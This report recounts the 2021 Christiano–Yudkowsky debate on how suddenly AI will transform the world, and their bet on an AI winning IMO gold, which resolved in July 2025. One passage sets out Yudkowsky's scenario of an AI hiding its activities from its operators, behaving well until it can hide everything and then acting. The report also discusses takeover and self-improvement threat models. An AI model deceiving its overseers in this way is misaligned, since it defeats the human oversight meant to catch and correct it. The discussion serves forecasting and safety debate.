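# The 2021 Christiano–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff and its search for bets

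## What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about and why they looked for bets

In the autumn of 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from harming people, argued online about how abruptly AI would change the world. Both expected AI to surpass human ability eventually. Christiano expected years of rising economic effects before that, while Yudkowsky expected the world to look roughly normal until some AI crossed a threshold, after which events would move too fast for anyone to respond. Neither persuaded the other, so they looked for near-term events on which their views gave different odds. They settled on one clear bet, about whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Yudkowsky, who gave the higher odds, won the bet in July 2025.

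Researchers use *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to abilities that transform or end the human-run world. This report uses *gradual takeoff* for Christiano's expectation that AI's usefulness and economic effect will rise steadily for years before that point, and *sudden takeoff* for Yudkowsky's expectation that the world will stay nearly normal and then change very fast. Christiano called his own view "slow takeoff", and people usually call Yudkowsky's "hard" or "fast" takeoff.

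The word "slow" is misleading because, as Christiano pointed out, AI that transforms the economy before superintelligence arrives has a large effect sooner. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues for replacing it with "smooth" and "sharp". Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description too, replying that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, measured from 2021, than he did, and that "sooner" is true only relative to the date of superintelligence.

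### The two men and the earlier debate

Yudkowsky had argued since at least 2008 that AI takeoff would be sudden. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 that Haggstrom (2013) calls his brainchild. In November and December 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* describes their subject as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions accumulating over decades, while Yudkowsky expected the change to take between hours and a few years. They debated again in person in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on how returns to investment in thinking ability might behave.

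Christiano had worked at the AI company OpenAI, where Scene Wiki's *Paul Christiano*, an index of mentions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists him among the top alignment researchers. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. By the time of the chats he was at his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. His February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

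### Christiano's case in "Takeoff Speeds"

In the essay, Christiano made a forecast about gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. He predicted that GWP would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling would similarly come before a two-year one.

Output that doubles in T years at a steady pace grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is just under 3% a year. An eight-year doubling needs about 9%, a four-year doubling about 19%, and a one-year doubling 100%. Christiano therefore predicted that the economy would grow for years at a rate no living person has seen, and only later reach the rate at which everything is clearly out of control. He chose output as a barometer because he thought other effects of AI, including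 military ones, would follow roughly the same course.

Christiano argued that for most things people build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one, he added, would have nearly the same effect on growth and military power. So if many well-funded groups are trying, somebody will build the slightly worse AI first, and the world will change then. He also made the argument in terms of money. If a group can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for somebody to raise half that sum and train an AI that merely transformed the world, since they would have had six months of enormous profits.

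The argument depends on competition. A crude early version has no effect on the world if nobody builds it, but Christiano argues that somebody will because so much money is at stake.

Economic history has only rough precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched the record for fast doublings of output with no slower doubling before them. In one case that nearly qualified, world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. Kokotajlo did not count it because output did double during the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so this was perhaps a different kind of case.

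Much practical planning depends on who is right. According to Alexander, a gradual takeoff would give people time to test AIs slightly below human level and to win government support. If takeoff were sudden, researchers would need to have solved the technical problems beforehand, without trial and error, while most people still thought transformative AI was decades away.

### Yudkowsky's reply

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, typing his objections into a chat channel as he read. This took him more than four and a half hours. Christiano joined at 10:15 that night, and they argued past midnight. The two later published the log, which includes both Yudkowsky's objections and the argument that followed.

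Christiano had described the fast view as one on which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected growth of around 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no 3,000% year at any point. He thought world output tends to return to its trend after a shock, and that only something as violent as an AI building its own molecular machinery could move it off that trend permanently. He also doubted that clever but limited AI could raise output much, because regulation and slow adoption would hold it back. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Regulation would not hold back an AI able to end the world, because it would not need approval to act.

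Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to the inference that slightly worse AI would have almost the same impact. He complained that Christiano kept appealing in his essay to an intuition that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. Yudkowsky could think of many counterexamples but had trouble naming a clear case where the intuition holds. For example, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no company before Amazon had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

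Yudkowsky thought a jump could occur either when technology turns into ability or when ability turns into impact. His example of the second was deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide everything has a reason to act. The difference in skill may be small, but the operators see nothing unusual until the end.

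Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, as an example of a jump from technology to ability. He said it contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overrating the break. Individual programmers had written the Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem, so Christiano thought a jump was to be expected, and he estimated it at a few years of ordinary progress. He thought nobody could produce a jump like that in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research.

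Yudkowsky returned to this point the next day, writing that big advances very often come from parts of large fields where few people are working. Plenty of companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about fifteen people with that kind of hardware was trying to build a similar system. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was similarly unusual among the transport projects the world was then spending money on. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human thought, will come from the crowded parts of the industry. Yudkowsky was willing to discuss a world in which it does, but refused to treat that world as the default.

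### Chimpanzees and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky relied most on the example of the human species. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the planet.

Christiano had anticipated this argument in the essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unmade for a very long time. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they would adopt such changes at once. Alexander compares the chimpanzee's situation to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it set one up, but a company that cared about profit would have had one from the start.

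Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that the curve should look at least somewhat different if people optimise for generality directly. But he thought human evolution was still evidence about what is possible. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and a modest number of them turned an animal that could not build a nuclear plant into one that could, with no separate training in physics or metallurgy. So for some possible designs for minds, a small change brings a great many abilities at once.

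The human case does seem to show that such a change exists, but Yudkowsky needed more than that. The two men were arguing about timing, and we can't tell from the human case whether AI developers will find the change before or after lesser systems have spread through the economy. Alexander came away persuaded that the comparison deserves little weight, and he noted that Yudkowsky kept returning to it despite having argued in 2013 for getting beyond analogies.

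The nuclear pile illustrates a different mechanism, feedback. Each neutron in the uranium can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. When *k* is 0.999, the reaction dies away, and one starting neutron leads to about 1,000 in total. When *k* is 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles roughly every 700 generations until something stops the reaction. Piles with these two values of *k* are almost identical in their engineering. Yudkowsky remarked that an almost critical pile did exist an hour before the first critical one at the University of Chicago.

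Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would speed up its own improvement. Christiano had written in an essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean a month or an hour, and that Christiano had assumed years without saying so. Christiano expected the feedback to speed up visibly, because AI that helped a little with research would arrive well before AI that could take it over.

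Alexander found the nuclear pile metaphor hard to apply. Neutrons leak away or get absorbed, but he could see no equivalent for an AI, so any system that can keep improving itself is "critical" in some sense. The important question is then how long each improvement takes, and the metaphor doesn't help answer it.

Yudkowsky offered his scenarios only as possibilities that nobody had ruled out. They were enough to show that a smooth series of precursors does not guarantee smooth effects. Christiano accepted this but still thought smooth effects were more likely.

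### Why they wanted predictions on record

The argument went on for ten weeks. MIRI lists a chat between Yudkowsky and the researcher Carl Shulman on 21 and 22 September, and another on 22 to 24 September in which Ajeya Cotra, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Christiano and Yudkowsky. The two held their last exchange, which included the near-term predictions, between 19 October and 27 November. The log of the first chat went online on 22 November, so readers were commenting on the September argument before the last exchange had finished. The final logs in the series were out by the end of February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 newsletter* (2022).

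By September each man believed that recent history supported his view. Yudkowsky wrote that people who agreed with Hanson's arguments in 2008 got "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, by the language model GPT-3 and by AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He thought progress from 2015 to 2020 had, if anything, been more abrupt than he expected, and he counted that as his own error. Christiano wrote in his first message in the chat that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied anything about those years, looked "much more wrong than right".

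Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking at the same events, and neither had written down beforehand what would count against him. A gradualist can nearly always find some measure that rose smoothly. Yudkowsky said that however sudden the end was, somebody would be able to look back and point to earlier systems that foreshadowed it. Christiano worried that if Yudkowsky never committed himself, any impressive new result could seem to vindicate him. He asked for bets about 2025, mostly to make it clearer in hindsight who had been right. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who wants to say that events took others by surprise has to be able to say something in advance about his own expectations.

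In the comments under the published log, Christiano offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. He admitted that he often saw results that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though fewer than he saw for his own, and that he might be misjudging what Yudkowsky would have predicted. Bets made in advance would correct for that. He would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out about as good as his own where they differed. He also admitted that he had found the commentary on his essay condescending and wanted a way to show that its author was wrong.

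Yudkowsky was willing to bet but less keen than Christiano. He suggested that Christiano publish his picture of the next five years and take credit if it came true, whether or not anyone had bet against him. Christiano preferred a direct comparison, since he was claiming to forecast better than Yudkowsky, not to meet an absolute standard.

Such a comparison needs events on which the two forecasts differ. Here, a *candidate bet* is any future event on which either man suggested their odds might differ. To *operationalise* a forecast is to state it precisely enough that observers will agree on whether it came true, and the *resolution* is the ruling on whether it did. The outcome can be informative even if the odds are not far apart. If one forecaster gives an event 20% and the other 10%, and it happens, the first earns one *bit of evidence* over the second for having given it twice the probability.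 If both gave it 20%, neither gains on the other, however surprising the event.

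## How the odds and terms of the Olympiad bet were set

The Olympiad bet began in the comments on the first published chat, in November 2021. Christiano had been listing his predictions for the next decade. He expected developers to train powerful AI mostly by having it imitate human behaviour over short stretches of work. He expected less of theorem-proving, the use of computers to find mathematical proofs, but thought it might be an important early indicator because researchers could test large models on it without spending billions of dollars.

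Yudkowsky suspected that he was the more optimistic of the two about theorem-proving. He did not expect it to be useful or profitable, but he thought it might yield some amazing demonstrations. He asked what Christiano thought it could not do within five years. Christiano said he would forecast by drawing roughly straight lines through existing measures of progress, such as those in the paper on GPT-f, a theorem-prover from OpenAI. He thought the IMO was significantly more than five years away. His median guess was that in five years programs would solve 10% of the problems on the contest's shortlist, excluding geometry and inequalities in three variables, which are unusually easy for a computer.

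Yudkowsky thought theorem-proving programs could improve a lot. Their algorithms looked odd to him, as if the field had yet to find its equivalent of the search method that made AlphaGo possible. He "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023, followed by AI beating the IMO in 2024. But he worried that Christiano might reconcile such an event with his own view afterwards, by saying that the earlier programs had only 700 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and that of course one with 70 billion could beat the IMO, since nobody had put much money in before. So Yudkowsky asked in advance whether it would count against that view.

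Christiano said that it would surprise him "at something like the 1% level", or perhaps more. He had not based this estimate on a trend line, because nobody can extrapolate that far from so early a start. The question would therefore test other parts of his thinking. He also wanted a number from Yudkowsky, because if "not surprised" meant only 2%, they should look for a less far-fetched event.

Yudkowsky gave a number after a commenter, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, put the chance of an AI winning the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025 at about 8%, with a median forecast of 2039. Yudkowsky put his own probability at 16% or more and said he would have to look into the subject before saying how much more. He later said he had doubled the Metaculus figure without knowing whether Christiano's was even lower than Metaculus's.

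Christiano's estimate was lower. He raised his figure for 2024 to perhaps 2%, still without looking at any Olympiad problems, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. He thought AI might well win gold long before it had a massive economic effect, and only the early date would surprise him. Yudkowsky admitted that the size of the gap made him nervous, and that hearing Christiano's 1% had probably shifted his own view somewhat. He still thought they should compare their unadjusted estimates.

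Yudkowsky also asked how far Christiano's "Nope Vision" extended, meaning how far ahead he could confidently say that something would not happen. He argued that people who say something will not happen within five or ten years are often right for a while, because most years are not the year it arrives, but that they keep saying it until about two years before it does. He had once asked a gathering of AI luminaries to name the least impressive thing that definitely could not be done in two years. After a silence, one named Winograd schemas, a test in which a program has to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI reached the stated level the year after the two years ended. Yudkowsky concluded that people can make such forecasts about two years ahead, except in very clear cases.

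Christiano answered that his range depended on how long and robust a trend he had to work from, and here he had very little. Few people had invested in theorem-proving, so developers could still increase the computing power many times. He expected to become less confident as programs got closer to gold, or much more confident if spending rose from $1 million to $1 billion and they still weren't close. Programs reached gold three years and eight months after this exchange, which fits Yudkowsky's rule, though this is only one case.

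### How contestants win gold

Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum is 42. Medals normally go to at most half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Most of the points are for proof. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points.

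The score needed for gold varies each year with the difficulty of the problems. It ranged from 25 to 31 points between 2011 and 2020, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*.

Christiano assumed that an AI would get no partial credit, so its score would always be a multiple of seven. It would need four full solutions in a year when the gold threshold was 28 points or lower, and five when the threshold was between 29 and 35. In 2014 and 2016 the threshold was 29, so a program with four perfect solutions would have missed gold by one point. A human contestant might have earned that point for a partial attempt at a fifth problem.

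### Christiano's review of ten past contests

Christiano had been at the IMO in 2008 and made his first estimates from memory. Ajeya Cotra suggested that he say which medal he meant, and he specified gold. He guessed that programs without deep learning (the training of large neural networks) could already solve 5–10% of problems with modest effort. He would not have been surprised to see 20–40% after a fairly serious attempt that added some deep learning. Bronze usually takes about three problems out of six, and gold, as he remembered, usually took five, with the difficulty rising steeply towards the end.

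When he looked at some recent contests, he found that he had significantly underestimated how often four solutions are enough for gold. He then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and judged whether a hypothetical, very impressive theorem-prover could have won gold in each. The table shows his verdicts next to the official thresholds.

| Year | Points needed for gold | Full solutions needed | Christiano's verdict |
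|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 28 | 4 | Seems possible |
| 2012 | 28 | 4 | Tough but possible |
| 2013 | 31 | 5 | Probably not possible |
| 2014 | 29 | 5 | Probably not possible |
| 2015 | 26 | 4 | Seems possible |
| 2016 | 29 | 5 | Probably not possible |
| 2017 | 25 | 4 | Tough but possible |
| 2018 | 31 | 5 | Tough but possible |
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | Tough but possible |
| 2020 | 31 | 5 | Unlikely |

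He thought two of the ten years were possible, four tough but possible, and four unlikely, which was "much easier" than he had expected. The four unlikely years each required five solutions, while the two possible years required only four. In 2011 a program could have skipped two problems, and the two that are normally hardest looked solvable by brute force anyway.

An AI would also get several tries. If two contests in ten are as favourable as those of 2011 and 2015, the chance of at least one such contest in four years is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Christiano expected that if DeepMind or OpenAI tried seriously, it would earn at least an honourable mention, with a reasonable chance of bronze. He thought the publicity might then justify a larger effort, or the laboratory could wait for an easy year.

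Christiano wrote that he was "feeling bad about my 4%" and deserved to lose some points for it regardless of what happened. He raised his forecast for gold to 8%, and said that other people's higher estimates had probably influenced him as well. None of the four contests had a gold cutoff as low as he had feared. Gold required 34 points in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so a program that earned no partial credit needed to solve five problems each year.

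He kept the 4% for a different event, that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at one of those contests. This was closer to his intuition that the hardest Olympiad problems, especially the ad hoc ones, are very hard for machines. To avoid arguments later, he fixed a rule for choosing the problem. It would be problem 6, the last on the second day, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In those cases it would be problem 3. The rule favours combinatorics over geometry because programs can often solve geometry problems through long algebraic calculation, which usually doesn't work for combinatorics.

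Christiano also suggested side bets. If an AI won gold, he gave only about a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would assign a higher probability to a leap straight past human level. If a model solved three or more problems, he was 50% confident that its algorithm would belong to a fairly narrow class that he could describe in advance. Yudkowsky did not take up either bet.

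### The terms of February 2022

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem-prover that had solved many problems from American school contests and two from the IMO. In response, Christiano (2022) restated both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and offered a last chance to adjust them. He put his own probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky's above 16%, that an AI that existed before the contest could win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. He had a separate forecast of under 4% for the hardest problem. The winner of the bet would get credit as a forecaster.

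Christiano took the time limits from the IMO Grand Challenge, whose proposed rules were stricter than the bet's. An AI must receive and answer each problem in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and the checker must be able to verify each proof within ten minutes. The AI gets four and a half hours for each set of three problems, with unlimited computing power but no internet access. Its makers must release it as open source before the first day. Gold still looked remote in September 2020, when Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Quanta Magazine that the project would probably have scored zero at that year's contest.

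Neither man wanted the open-source condition. Yudkowsky called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast fail even if the technical ability existed, and he did not want to predict whether a company would give its program away. Christiano did not expect anyone to publish the weights, the numbers a finished model runs on, and didn't care whether they did. He also noted that the Metaculus forecast of 8% included this condition. Since a winning AI seemed unlikely to be open-source, he thought the Metaculus forecasters were closer to Yudkowsky than the 8% suggested. Barnett guessed that most of them had not noticed the condition.

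Dropping the Grand Challenge's full rules probably decided the bet, since Christiano would probably have won under them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in 2025. But in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Eric Wieser wrote that he did not think anyone was claiming to have met the challenge's presumed conditions, and another participant agreed that the results involved neither Lean nor reproducibility.

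Christiano had written only that the time controls "etc." of the Grand Challenge applied, which left it unclear whether an AI had to work in Lean. According to a trader on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he later said he would concede whether the AI used ordinary or formal language.

The deadline was harder to settle because the two forecasts used slightly different ones. Yudkowsky had given his 16% to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and had suggested testing it on past Olympiad problems that the AI had not trained on. Christiano required the AI to exist before the contest it was tested on, and the last contest before the end of 2025 was in July. A model finished in October 2025 that could solve the July problems without having seen them would have met Yudkowsky's condition but not Christiano's. In the post, Christiano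 combined the two forecasts under his own wording and left Yudkowsky's deadline in the quotation above it.

About five months before the 2025 contest, two traders on Manifold noticed the difference in wording and argued over whether OpenAI's newest model could settle the bet by scoring gold on the 2024 problems. One thought it could, if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen them. The other replied that the model had not existed before the 2024 contest. Christiano then wrote that he would judge only on the 2025 IMO and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. The difference never had to be resolved, because the winning models were tested on the 2025 problems that July.

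Christiano's rule for the hardest problem drew more criticism than the forecast for gold. One commenter pointed out that the people who set the contest do not care whether a problem is hard for machines. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality that a program could prove in one line with the right tool. Christiano conceded the point. He roughly estimated that over four contests there might be a 10% chance that the rule would pick such an inequality, and that a serious program would have perhaps a 50% chance of solving it. Together these give a 5% chance of success, which exceeds his own 4% even before counting other ways to succeed.

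Another commenter, who had won a silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of a harder contest, thought Christiano had put the two probabilities too close together. The five easiest problems of 2015 included two in geometry and two more of types that suit specialised programs. A machine could have scored 35 that year, well above the gold threshold, without solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. Christiano found this plausible. Gold was therefore an imperfect test of his original intuition, because a program might win it in a year when enough of the problems were mechanical.

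A bronze or silver medal would not count. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that one of these would be an AI's best result, and said Yudkowsky would get no credit for that outcome unless he committed to a forecast on it. Christiano expected Yudkowsky's probabilities to be more spread out across the possible results.

### How much credit the bet could give

Christiano encouraged Yudkowsky to name a figure higher than 16%, but Yudkowsky never did. Christiano argued that a forecaster who expects a lot of credit for being right should state a high probability in advance, so that he loses correspondingly more if he is wrong. After posting the terms and emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

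If an event happens, the credit in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of one forecaster's probability to the other's. If it doesn't happen, the calculation uses their probabilities that it wouldn't.

- **An AI wins gold:** Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- **No AI wins gold:** Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth.

The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano had the better chance of winning but would gain little from a prediction that Yudkowsky largely shared. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, he would have lost 2 bits in July 2025, so raising his estimate after an evening with old Olympiad problems halved his loss.

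Neither man could expect to learn much from this bet alone. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano's was about 0.04 bits. They would have needed 20 to 25 independent bets like this one for the better forecaster to expect a one-bit lead.

Christiano had made a similar point in November with an example of eight bets, in which he gives each event 4% and Yudkowsky gives it 12%. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by 0.96 / 0.88, or about 1.09, so if none of the eight happens, he is ahead by a factor of about 2, or one bit. If exactly one happens, Yudkowsky gains a factor of 3 on that event and loses a factor of 1.09 on each of the other seven, which leaves him ahead by a factor of about 1.6 (Christiano's quick estimate was about 1.5). If two happen, Yudkowsky is ahead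 by a factor of about 5.3.

Assuming the events are independent, Christiano would win every bet 72% of the time if his own odds were right and 36% of the time if Yudkowsky's were. Unlike a single bet, a portfolio like this lets someone who thinks surprises are rare earn real credit for a run of uneventful years. In the post, Christiano regretted not having a larger portfolio. He and Yudkowsky had looked for more disagreements, including events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no other clear-cut ones that would resolve in time.

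### What Christiano said he would conclude from a loss

Christiano also stated beforehand how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden or "hard" takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that gold would be significant evidence that social facts and engineering effort set the pace of AI more than gradual, smooth scaling does. It would also suggest that he was overconfident in general, since he thought people had a clear enough picture of the future to be surprised by such a result.

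Raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% would double the odds, and raising his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50% would multiply them by 2.3. Because he gave an AI gold an 8% chance, consistency would also have required him to lower both probabilities slightly after four years without a win, to about 24% for transformative AI by 2040 and about 28% for a sudden takeoff.

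In the same post Christiano gave reasons to think the bet was weak evidence about the deeper disagreement. He called it mostly a brute test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for theorem-proving, so the result would not favour either man's theory of intelligence. The field had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet could not show whether extrapolating trends works. Few people had invested in theorem-proving, so a jump there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Theorem-proving also had little economic importance, so the result would not show whether investors put a lot of money into the valuable parts of AI well before a takeoff.

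This list is hard to reconcile with his promise to go from 30% to 50% on a sudden takeoff. His argument for gradual takeoff rested on competition and investment, and he had just said that the bet tested neither. Moving to 50% makes more sense as a response to being badly surprised by AI at all, but in that case a surprise in almost any other area should have moved him about as much.

Another dispute was over how much a win should raise anyone's opinion of Yudkowsky. Christiano had first written that an observer who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if an AI won gold, and otherwise give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. Those factors follow from the odds if the observer has only the two forecasts to judge by. A commenter thought a factor of two was far too large, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and proposed something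 like 1.05 for a Yudkowsky win and 1.005 for a Christiano win. The commenter would also have given Yudkowsky more credit for a gold in 2022 than for one in 2025.

Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. He wrote that observers had other evidence about both men, and that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

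Christiano was also uneasy about how common Yudkowsky's view might be. When a reader said they would take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, Christiano replied that he believed most people working in deep learning would too, and would go even higher than 16%. He guessed, with less confidence, that most academics in AI would side with him instead. If he was right about people in deep learning, a gold medal would show that he had been too pessimistic, but not that Yudkowsky had seen anything his critics had missed. Christiano wrote that he would have loved Yudkowsky to have the more contrarian position. Another reader in the thread put the chance of gold at 30%, and a third had just bet the price on Manifold down from 58% to 40%, thinking it a bargain.

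## How the Olympiad bet was settled and what the result showed

Yudkowsky first came close to winning the bet in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind programs together solved four of that year's IMO problems perfectly. This gave them 28 points, one short of gold.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes both programs. AlphaProof uses a language model to help search for proofs in Lean, which verifies them, and it learns from each verified proof. It worked through millions of problems in the weeks before the contest and kept training during the contest on variations of the contest problems. It solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians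 Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former IMO gold medallists, marked the solutions under the contest's rules.

The programs also exceeded the bet's time limit. After people translated the problems into formal language by hand, the programs solved one within minutes but took up to three days on the others. They may have earned as few as seven points within the limit.

People following the bet argued over whether this result would have won a similar bet on silver. One noted that three of the solved problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and that the formal version of problem 6 already contained the answer, 2. Gowers explained that nobody had told AlphaProof the answer. It had generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples and worked on a shortlist. The remaining issue was the time limit, which some thought hardly mattered because DeepMind could have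 spread the search over more computers. Others replied that DeepMind had not done so, and that a bet on silver would therefore still have failed.

### Two gold scores in July 2025

The 2025 contest began on 15 July, and four days later Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, earning 35 points out of 42. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement at length. The model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and finalised a score only when all three agreed. Wei's colleague Noam Brown added that the model was a general reasoning model that could think for hours, not one built for the IMO.

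Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July. Its system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, was also a language model. It explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them before answering. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), it also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. DeepMind had trained it on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and included general hints on approaching IMO problems in its instructions. The IMO's coordinators marked its answers by the criteria they use for students. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

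Gold required exactly 35 points, so neither model had a point to spare. Of the 630 contestants, 72 won gold, according to Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*

### Whether the results met the terms

Christiano had posted detailed judging rules on Manifold before the contest. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had answered enough of the 2025 problems fully correctly to earn gold.

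Without partial credit, an AI needed five complete solutions, and both models had exactly five. He was willing to let companies mark their own work if the marks looked defensible, and he would not quibble over six points versus seven. If the marking was seriously in doubt, he would imagine an effective team leader arguing the AI's case to the jury, then settle according to his own probability that the answers deserved full credit. He did not need this procedure for Google's answers because the IMO had marked them. OpenAI chose its own graders but published the proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reasoned in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that somebody would have spotted a serious error within a few days.

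The rules let an AI generate many candidate proofs as long as it chose one to submit. If people translated the problems into a formal language, the AI still had to find any required answer itself, which was the point in dispute in 2024. Both winning models worked from the original problems, so the translation rules did not apply.

Christiano allowed four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a company did not say how long a costly system had run, even when he asked, he would assume it had exceeded the limit. Both companies reported staying within it.

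The remaining rules were meant to stop a company from choosing its entrant after seeing the results. Before the contest, the software had to be written, the computers had to exist, and someone had to have chosen which version would compete. A company could not run a hundred systems, or make a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each, and report whichever one won gold. It could divide its computers among a hundred approaches, giving each 1% of the total, if the system itself selected the answer. Gemini's parallel reasoning appears to fit this exception.

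Outsiders had the least evidence on these last rules. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct but did not examine the model or how Google had used it. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mowshowitz quotes, explained how much such details matter. A team of students would do much better if its leader could rewrite the questions, let all six students work together, submit only the best answer to each problem, or quietly withdraw after a bad day. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance.

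Christiano had decided beforehand to give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt less than a week after the contest and there was no clear sign that it had adjusted its system after a failure. Both announcements came within a week of the first paper. A spurious result is also less likely because two rival companies solved the same five problems, and each would have had to break the rules separately.

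Traders on Manifold were uncertain until the end. The price stood at 69% soon after the 2024 silver result and between 81% and 85% early in 2025, when one trader called the change from a year before "a pretty crazy vibeshift". By 12 July it had fallen to 45%. Some traders doubted that an AI could do combinatorics or finish in four and a half hours. After OpenAI's announcement the price jumped to 93%. A commenter under Christiano's original post thought the announcement did not yet meet the bet's standards but came very close. The market then resolved to YES, and another commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

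The market required an acknowledgement from only one of the two men. Before the contest, Yudkowsky wrote on Manifold that he expected him and Christiano to work out how the debate had settled "from our own viewpoints", and hoped they would write it up.

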